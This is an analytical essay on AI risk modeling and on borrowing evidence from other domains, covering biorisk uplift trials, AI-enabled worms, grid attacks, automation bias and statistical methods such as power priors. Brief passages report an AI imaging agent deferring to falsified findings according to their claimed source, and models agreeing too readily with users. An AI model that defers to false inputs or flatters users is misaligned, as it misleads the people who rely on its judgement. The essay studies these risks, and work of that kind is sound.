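The trial provides some evidence about his first threshold. A standard calculation from its counts gives a 95% interval for AI's effect of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. Chatbots from mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of a 10-point increase, at least on these tasks.

Most forecasters expected success at the tasks to correlate strongly with the ability to make influenza, but the result changed their view of the overall danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

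A fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase in success among science graduates, together with his other changes, raises the risk sevenfold. The two results need not conflict, because the forecasters' question included laboratory accidents, which coaching beginners would barely affect. But both suggest that analysts shouldn't assume risk rises in proportion to laboratory skill.

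### Computer worms and the power grid

An analyst can reuse a risk model's structure in another domain without reusing its figures. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which John Halstead and Righetti published in July 2026, does this for worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. It covers worms that destroy data and divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage.

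Halstead and Righetti used evidence about cyberattacks in this structure. They studied past cases, taking WannaCry and NotPetya as models of the worms they had in mind, and surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters. They also found a different bottleneck, which is that attackers would need to exploit rare flaws that let a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

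GovAI concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to create computer worms, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. If the ability became widely available, survey respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm causes $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. GovAI warns that the survey was small and the evidence fragmentary. Still, analysts can study the damage from past worms, while they have no epidemic caused by a lone attacker to study.

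Evidence from the right domain can also be a poor guide if the event is much larger than anything on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists another July 2026 report, by Matthew van der Merwe, on whether AI could enable catastrophic cyberattacks on the American power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

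If disruption is measured as the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days, the catastrophe would come to 700 million person-days and the worst recorded attack to about 70,000. An analyst can't simply scale up the smaller attack, because what limits the attackers and the repairs may be different at the larger scale, even within the same harm domain. Engineers who can restore one region by hand may be unable to restore a third of the country that way, and attackers who can disable a few substations may be unable to disable thousands.

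### SaferAI's six-step method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, offers a more general method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each stage.
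3. Estimate the factors without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each level of performance would change the factors.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The fifth step also involves a transfer, because it relies on expert judgement to connect measured benchmark scores to real attacks. Experts consider a test task, suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to succeed at part of a real attack.

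Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the modelled risk. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, and the researchers used a language model to simulate experts so that they could cover more scenarios. Its probability estimates were close to the human experts', but it often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Two sets of estimates can therefore match on a step's chance of success and still differ on the total harm.

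SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it would also suit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. They argue that these risks also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They make no such claim about bias or the labour market.

Those shared features justify trying the method elsewhere, but they don't ensure that it will work as well there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the method's baseline comes from historical data. Cybersecurity has plenty of past incidents, although *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes scarce data and rapid change as major problems even in that field. Epidemics started by lone attackers have no such history. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control over AI has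 no AI-free baseline.

Expert review may also be a weaker check outside cybersecurity. The researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer. A reviewer in a field with no past attacks would have less experience to draw on in recognising a false figure.

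Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. This weakness would matter more in biology. In most of the sources Righetti compared, a large epidemic killed between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. When he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. An analyst who moved the method from ransomware to epidemics without changing how it handles extremes could miss much of the expected harm.

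### Explicit numbers and false precision

The best argument for publishing such estimates is that critics can see exactly what they disagree with. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may hold very different views without noticing. If one thinks 1% of science graduates could make a virus and the other thinks 0.02%, they know what evidence would help settle the disagreement. Readers can also see the inconsistencies in Righetti's report because he gave numbers. He also published an interactive version of his model, so readers can replace any figure they doubt.

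Numbers can also show how causes interact. In Righetti's model, raising only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to attack, to one per million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both brings the total above 100,000. Someone describing the risk in words might mention both causes without showing how much worse they are together.

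Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates let regulators set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation engineers can base their estimates of failure rates on long records of components and flights. Comparing an estimate of AI risk with a similar limit may make the estimate seem more reliable than its inputs justify.

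Righetti's comparison with a $100 billion threshold for severe harm shows the danger of filling gaps this way. He values each life at about $8.75 million, so his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to about $105 billion. His reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $53 billion. He describes the two sets of estimates as similar, which is accurate given their ranges, but only his own exceeds the threshold.

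Scholars have long disputed whether probabilities are suitable for assessing terrorism risk at all. Righetti cites critics of probabilistic models and notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models to reach very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Some scholars recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach that keeps a discussion of the threat alongside the figures. In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions yet.

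It will take a long time to learn from experience whether Righetti's headline figures are right. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual probability of one is 0.15%, and still 90% if it is 1.0%, so ten years without an epidemic would barely distinguish the two. Researchers can test the intermediate figures much sooner, as the forecasting survey did by asking for predictions before a trial's results came out. Murray and colleagues hope to do the same with trials of AI help in cyberattacks. Those trials would show whether the factors in their models predict anything before anyone relies on the totals.

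## Does evidence on pilots and autopilots hold for people who rely on AI?

In flight simulations, people often followed a computer's wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Bengio and colleagues apply this finding to AI, and the trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly found an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect has varied widely, and training has not eliminated it.

### The cockpit experiments

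Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

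Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors.

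Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 against 83.68). The averages imply that a correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, while a failure of the aid lowered it by about 52. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. That threshold is rough, because students might have been more careful with a worse aid, but it shows that an aid can cause new errors and still be worth having.

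In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there.

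Complacency is a related failure, in which people monitor an automated system too little. Ong, Merle and colleagues give an example in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly, and the plane became too slow to stay in the air.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If their account also applies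 to AI, we would expect doctors who know that a model makes mistakes to still follow some of its wrong advice.

### Medicine before language models

Researchers found the effect in medicine before doctors began using language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these results don't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

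Part of the effect may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, whichever label it carried.

Other studies found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. People paid by the task have little reason to check an answer, so some of the bias may have been lack of effort.

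### Trials of wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

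These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three patients they concerned, the average loss on those patients was 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss on those patients could have been around 40 points among participants who did. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the first group missing the help of correct recommendations rather than from the errors making their reasoning worse.

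A simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors shows why a comparison without AI matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) randomly chose whether doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions during each of 260 voice consultations. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. So at most 17 percentage points of the agreement could be due to the assistant, and the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which doctors listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

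*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) had no such comparison. In the study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 fictional cases, 11 of which came with wrong AI recommendations. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and lost points for mistakes.

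A model's own errors can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model that cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

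Citations seem to have made a large difference. When the model was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would make both the answers and their sources look better.

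There is less evidence from real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined an AI system in African primary care. Evaluators judged 115 of its responses, or 7.8%, to contain potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 22% of these fully and 37% partly. A randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, and the physicians may have made little use of the chatbot.

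### How far the size varied

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applied the same measure to two groups. Misleading AI advice reduced laypeople's accuracy on an art task from 51% to 34%, and professionals' accuracy on a dermatology task from 51% to 44%. The table compares how often people gave in to wrong advice in these and other settings.

| Setting | Wrong advice that people followed |
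|---|---|
| Students in the cockpit simulation | 65% |
| Nurses and physicians, fictional cases | 50% |
| Physicians, dermatology questions with citations | 35% of cases where they had been right |
| Laypeople, art task | 33% of cases where they had been right |
| Professionals, dermatology task | 15% of cases where they had been right |
| Clinicians in African primary care | 22% fully, another 37% partly |

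An analyst who applied the 65% cockpit rate would have overestimated the rate in every row, by a factor of more than four in the professional dermatology task. Differences in what was measured explain part of the spread, but no single rate would have fit all these settings.

### Good advice that people ignored

People also reject advice they should take. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed fictional patients. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model must have missed much of the help it could have given.

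*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar problem with an AI that reads images. Clinicians disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted its diagnosis and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Professors were the most likely to reject it.

Automation bias is therefore a poor description of how people treat AI in general, because people also reject correct advice that would have helped them. Participants in the professional dermatology task resisted most wrong advice, but when they had been wrong, they accepted correct advice only 10% of the time. Laypeople in the art task did so 31% of the time. In the art task, the people who best resisted misleading advice also tended to be less accurate when the AI was right.

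### Training, experience and remedies from aviation

The trial in Pakistan supports Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training, since 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss. But every physician received the training, so it may still have reduced the loss. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits before they worked on a case with a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they apparently could not tell when its influence was harmful.

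Experience protects people more than the aviation research might suggest. It did so among the radiologists, and the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey, who claimed only that experts are affected too. Experts may resist wrong advice partly because they discount all advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

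There is less evidence for aviation's remedies than for its diagnosis of the problem. Medicine has already adopted surgical checklists from aviation, and Ong and colleagues propose adding regular practice without automation and simulator sessions in which the AI fails. These proposals have not been tested as treatments for automation bias. Practice without AI mainly addresses loss of skill, which is a different problem. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists who regularly used AI had a detection rate for precancerous growths 6 percentage points lower once they worked without it.

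Aviation's rule that pilots may use an automatic landing system only within its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, seems especially hard to apply to language models. A language model has no comparable limits and can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Asking the model to explain its answers is not a dependable substitute. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

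### Why this transfer did better than others

The cockpit experiments and the medical trials studied much the same situation: a person with some judgement of their own receives advice from a machine and decides whether to check it. Although the machines were very different, human attention had the same limits in both settings, and this shared mechanism makes the analogy stronger. Social media and chatbots, by contrast, affect their users partly through different mechanisms.

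Researchers had also varied the people, the task and the machine before anyone applied the finding to language models. An analyst in 2023 could draw on studies of students, pilots and radiologists, and on a theory of when the problem arises. An effect found only in cockpits might have depended on something specific to flying.

The borrowed claim was also modest, predicting only that some people would follow wrong advice, not how many. Researchers could also test it directly and safely, because wrong advice about a fictional patient harms nobody. Analysts who need a figure for doctors can now use one from studies of doctors, and the cockpit research remains useful mainly for suggesting what to test next.

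### Where it may stop holding

Participants in these experiments had some independent way to catch errors. The students had accurate gauges, and the physicians had the patient's details and their own training. Someone who supervises many AI agents may have neither the time nor the knowledge to check their work. Suppose 50 agents each complete four tasks an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. The supervisor can check only 12 of the 200 tasks completed each hour, so about 94% of the errors will get through even if the supervisor has no automation bias.

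Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that complacency would make matters worse, because the supervisor has many competing tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. The effect may therefore run in the same direction for this kind of work, but the rates in the table cannot show how many errors a supervisor would miss.

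AI errors may also be much rarer than the errors in these experiments. The students' aid failed on 12% of events, and the medical experiments with deliberate errors used rates from 30% to 52%. People who encounter one error in a thousand answers might stop looking for errors, but the total harm could still fall because there would be fewer errors to miss.

If an AI becomes reliably better than the people checking it, wrongly overruling it may become the bigger problem. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI working together. That argument concerns average accuracy, but an organisation may still want a person to be able to stop a rare, disastrous action.

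Companies may use AI models instead of people to check other models' work, which removes the main reason for applying findings about human attention. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested an AI agent's response to false findings and found that it depended on who had supposedly supplied them. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people did worse with wrong advice regardless of its supposed source, so even the closest human result did not predict the agent's behavior.

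## How should an analyst use evidence from another domain?

Before using a finding from another domain, an analyst should write down the exact claim it is meant to support. The cockpit experiments were good evidence that some doctors would follow an AI's wrong advice, but not that 65% would. The analyst can then compare the source and target domains on seven points, each of which mattered in at least one earlier case.

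### Seven things to compare

| What should match | Case that shows why | What is still usable if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Instagram harms some users through comparison with their peers, whom chatbot users don't see | Neither the number nor the mechanism |
| Bottleneck | Manual work held novices back in the laboratory, while AI agents took over the limiting step in cyberattacks | The mechanism, for steps the two tasks share |
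| People and exposure | An open argument with a chatbot moved opinion ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument | The mechanism, and the number if the analyst can reweight it |
| Outcome measure | Righetti applied a surgical error rate per operation to single laboratory steps | The mechanism |
| Baseline | The cell-growing result predicts 5% or 17.5% success from a baseline of 4%, depending on the method | The mechanism, and a range of numbers |
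| Response of attackers and defenders | Software owners can install a patch, but nobody can patch an immune system | The mechanism, until people adapt |
| Generation of AI system | Agents from 2026 solved cyber challenges that most people using 2025 chatbots could not finish | The mechanism, and sometimes a lower limit |

Only a different mechanism rules out using the evidence at all, because the analyst then has no reason to expect even the direction of the effect to be the same. Any of the other six differences can make a number unusable, but the analyst can still use the mechanism to decide where to look for harm.

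A number belongs in a risk model only if all seven points match or the analyst can correct for those that don't. The transport formula can adjust for a different mix of people if the effect in each subgroup carries over, and researchers can often measure a baseline before AI has caused any harm. Differences in outcome or bottleneck are harder to correct, because the analyst would need to know how one outcome relates to the other, or how often people get past the limiting step in the target.

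An old finding that AI models helped novices probably holds for more capable models too, as a reader commenting on SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out. The remaining question is whether the developers' safeguards hold. An old finding of no effect gives much less assurance, because the next generation may help novices even if the last one did not.

An analyst using these criteria in early 2026 could have predicted from the biology trial that AI would help beginners get started on cyber challenges. The criteria would not have supported applying the trial's 1.42 figure to those challenges, because the limiting step and the outcome were different. This test favors the criteria, since they were drawn from the same cases. Nobody has checked whether analysts who use such a list predict new results better than analysts who don't.

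### How medicine discounts indirect evidence

Medical guideline panels often have to advise on a treatment that nobody has tested on the patients in question. Many panels rate their evidence with GRADE, a system with four levels of certainty. The review *Interventions for quitting vaping* defines them. At the top level, reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and at the bottom they think the true effect is probably substantially different.

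*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how panels should treat indirect evidence. A panel specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome it cares about, and checks how the available studies differ on each. If a difference would probably change the effect substantially, the panel lowers its certainty by one level, sometimes two. The vaping review lowered its certainty in one result by two levels because the studies had all tested the same text-message programme on similar people.

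Differences in outcome are the most likely to justify a lower rating. Some treatments for kidney disease improve calcium and phosphate levels in the blood, but patients care about fractures and heart attacks, and changes in blood chemistry predict those poorly. Guyatt and colleagues would therefore lower the rating by two levels, but they suggest that evidence on bone density, which predicts fractures better, may be lowered by only one. Scores on AI benchmarks have the same weakness when an analyst uses them to estimate harm, because a model can improve at a test without a matching increase in its usefulness to an attacker.

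Indirect evidence can still be better than direct evidence. Reviewers wanted to know how much more dialysis patients would bleed with mechanical heart valves than with tissue valves. Mechanical valves require long-term blood-thinning drugs. Direct studies provided only very low-certainty evidence, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of warfarin, a blood thinner, in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as common with warfarin (ratio 2.99, 95% interval 1.46 to 6.13), and the reviewers rated this evidence as moderate certainty even after lowering the rating for indirectness.

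Evidence about warfarin can transfer from one illness to another because the drug thins the blood whatever the patient's illness. Guyatt and colleagues advise that a drug's side effects usually carry over between illnesses better than its benefits do. Some flaws in AI models may also carry over between domains. A model that agrees too readily with its users could do so in a medical conversation as well as a personal one, but the amount of harm would depend on what the users did next.

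GRADE also deals with changes in the treatment or the disease. Guideline writers for diabetes technology either leave out studies of obsolete glucose monitors or include them with lower certainty. During the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization recommended certain antibodies after trials found that they saved lives. When laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new omicron variant much less well, its panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials. AI analysts could do the same when a quick test on a new model contradicts an older trial.

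GRADE users seldom lower a rating because the patients studied differ from the patients of interest, since relative effects in medicine tend to be similar across groups. Borrowing this practice for AI risk assessment would be risky because that similarity may not hold outside medicine. Vivalt's results show that the effects of development programmes can differ greatly between places, and AI has shown different effects on novices and experts.

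Guyatt and colleagues also cite a study of medical recommendations labelled "expert opinion", which found that most were really based on indirect evidence. Expert estimates in AI risk models may also be based on unstated evidence from other domains. An analyst can ask each expert which past cases they had in mind.

### Giving borrowed data partial weight

GRADE lowers confidence in an estimate but does not produce a new one. An analyst who has some direct data can combine them with source data from another domain using a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It multiplies the weight of the source data by a factor between 0, which excludes them, and 1, which gives them the same weight as data from the target domain. The name comes from raising the likelihood of the source data (how well each possible effect would explain them) to the power of that factor.

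The calculation is simple if both estimates have roughly bell-shaped errors. The standard error of an estimate measures how far chance typically moves it from the true value, and an estimate's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Discounting the source data divides the square of their standard error by the discount factor, and so multiplies their weight by that factor (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022, *Power priors for replication studies*).

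combined estimate = (factor × source weight × source estimate + direct weight × direct estimate) ÷ (factor × source weight + direct weight)

Suppose the borrowed effect is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, and a small direct study finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. Their weights are 100 and 25. With the borrowed effect at full weight, the combined estimate is (100 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.10) ÷ 125 = 0.34. If the factor is one tenth, its weight falls to 10 and the combined estimate is (10 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.10) ÷ 35 = 0.19.

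| Factor | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.15 to 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.29 to 0.49 |

The main criticism of the method is that the factor is hard to choose, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*. The paper suggests thinking of the factor as the share of the source study's participants that the analyst counts. At a factor of one tenth, a trial with 153 participants counts as about 15. Experts may find it easier to say how many participants they would count than to pick an abstract number.

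*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual ways to set the factor. Experts can choose it in advance, or the analyst can calculate it from how well the source and direct data agree. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* describes trials of a procedure for high blood pressure that used the second approach. The researchers chose a formula beforehand that would reduce the weight of their pilot data if the new results looked different.

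With only two studies, however, an analyst can learn little from the data about the right factor. In the example above, the direct result is most probable if the factor is 0.2, which gives a combined estimate of 0.23. But that result is only about 1.1 times as probable at 0.2 as at full weight. Pawel and colleagues found the same problem with a real psychology experiment and its replication. Even though both estimated an effect of 0.21, the plausible values of the factor ran from 0.12 to 1.

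For most AI risks, then, people will have to choose the factor. They should know the target domain, have no stake in the answer, and decide before seeing the direct result, so that they can't pick a factor to get the conclusion they prefer. They can use the seven comparisons to explain their choice. Drug regulators have begun to set expectations for this kind of borrowing. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance, covers data from earlier trials. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists safeguards for borrowing among its core requirements, along with checking in advance how a trial design would perform.

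An AI analyst can do a simple version of that check by supposing that the source is irrelevant. If the true effect in the target were zero, the combined estimate in the example would average 0.32 with the source at full weight and 0.11 with it at one tenth. An analyst who can't accept an error of 0.32 should not give the source full weight.

The analyst should also repeat the calculation with several factors. *RAndomized Clinical Trial Of NAfamostat Mesylate*, which tested a drug for covid-19, describes a plan to use its source data at full weight, half weight and no weight. It helps to find the factor at which the decision changes. If a safeguard is worth adopting only when the effect is above 0.25, the factor in the example has to be above 0.25 as well. Two experts who prefer factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would then both adopt the safeguard, so they don't need to agree on a factor.

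A power prior can't correct a source estimate that is too high. When there are no direct data, as with many AI harms, the estimate in the example stays at 0.40 whatever factor the analyst chooses, and only the interval changes. With a factor of one tenth, the interval runs from −0.22 to 1.02. An analyst who suspects that selective publication has inflated a result should therefore shrink it before applying the factor. The standard method also doesn't adjust for outcomes on different scales, as *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) notes, so no factor can convert a count of cell cultures into a count of breached computers.

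### The reference class problem

If no study has measured an effect, an analyst may start from how often similar events have happened. This requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. But every event belongs to many classes. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he counts himself among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

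Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argues that the reference class problem affects every useful account of probability, including those that define a probability as a degree of belief. People who hold such an account don't need to count cases, but if evidence is supposed to constrain their beliefs, they still have to decide which evidence is relevant. Hájek concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so a forecaster should always say what a probability is conditional on.

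The choice of comparison cases can matter a lot. In Righetti's comparisons for real-world obstacles, the success rates for weapons attempts, plots against presidents and heists average 37%, or 16% without the heists. An analyst could defend either set of cases.

Forecasters often call an estimate based on past cases the "outside view" and contrast it with an "inside view" based on the details of the new case. In a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people were using the term for many other methods, including extrapolating trends, deferring to other people's opinions and correcting for one's own biases. Research that supports estimating from similar past cases doesn't show that those other methods work. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method.

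His advice is useful in arguments about AI catastrophe. Someone who calls it unlikely "on the outside view" may be thinking of the record of new technologies or of failed predictions of doom, while an opponent may be thinking of what happened to less capable species when humans arrived. Both are choosing a reference class, but the phrase "outside view" doesn't identify which one. They would do better to name the class, explain why its cases share a mechanism with the new case, and report the rates in the classes they rejected. An analyst who uses several sources can also give each its own factor in a power prior, an approach that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes for clinical trials.

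### RiskLens and the choice of past incidents

Software can now help analysts find relevant cases. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that compares a new AI product with 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the user the five it ranks as most relevant. The system also suggests how a similar failure might happen in the new product and how to prevent it.

RiskLens's ranking depends on how similar the texts are and on whether the product and the incident share features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. To set how much each feature counts, Tang and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o, a language model, had rated for relevance. RiskLens therefore learned to predict GPT-4o's relevance ratings. Nobody has tested whether products went on to cause the kinds of harm that RiskLens had ranked highly.

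GPT-4o also judged the results, preferring RiskLens's suggestion to a simpler text-matching system's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). One of the researchers rated 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance that the preferences make sense to a person. A test on later products gave a similar result, 85.3%, but GPT-4o was again the judge.

The training also rewarded some surface similarity, because one of the six qualities GPT-4o rated was whether the product and incident belonged to the same field. After interviewing users, the researchers added 13 features, including the failure mechanism. In the new model, a match in mechanism counted for less than half as much as a match in field of use or deployment setting. An analyst who followed Hesse would want mechanism to count for more than either, since two products in the same field can fail for unrelated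 reasons.

Still, RiskLens can find useful cases that people might miss. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. The products have little in common, but both store sensitive information that a similar fault could expose. In a study with 21 people who knew AI well, participants rated their risk assessments more highly after using the system. The study had no control group, so the assessments might have improved simply because participants thought about the problem for longer.

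The system is therefore best used to collect mechanisms to investigate. Its interface also displays likelihood ratings, but an incident database alone can't supply a probability because it doesn't record how many similar products caused no incident.

### Making direct evidence easier to reuse

Borrowing evidence would be safer if researchers reported what analysts in other domains need to know. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people. Several would help with the seven comparisons. Under these guidelines, researchers should describe participants' expertise and experience with AI, state when a finding should not be extrapolated, and say beforehand how they expect AI to produce the effect. They should also collect chat logs and interviews that show what actually happened.

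The guidelines include a template for stating results, which for the laboratory trial would give something like "Among mostly inexperienced students, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 language models changed the completion rate for the core tasks from 6.6% with internet access alone to 5.2%. Any wider claim needs more evidence." This wording makes clear that the result does not cover cyberattacks, trained biologists or current models.

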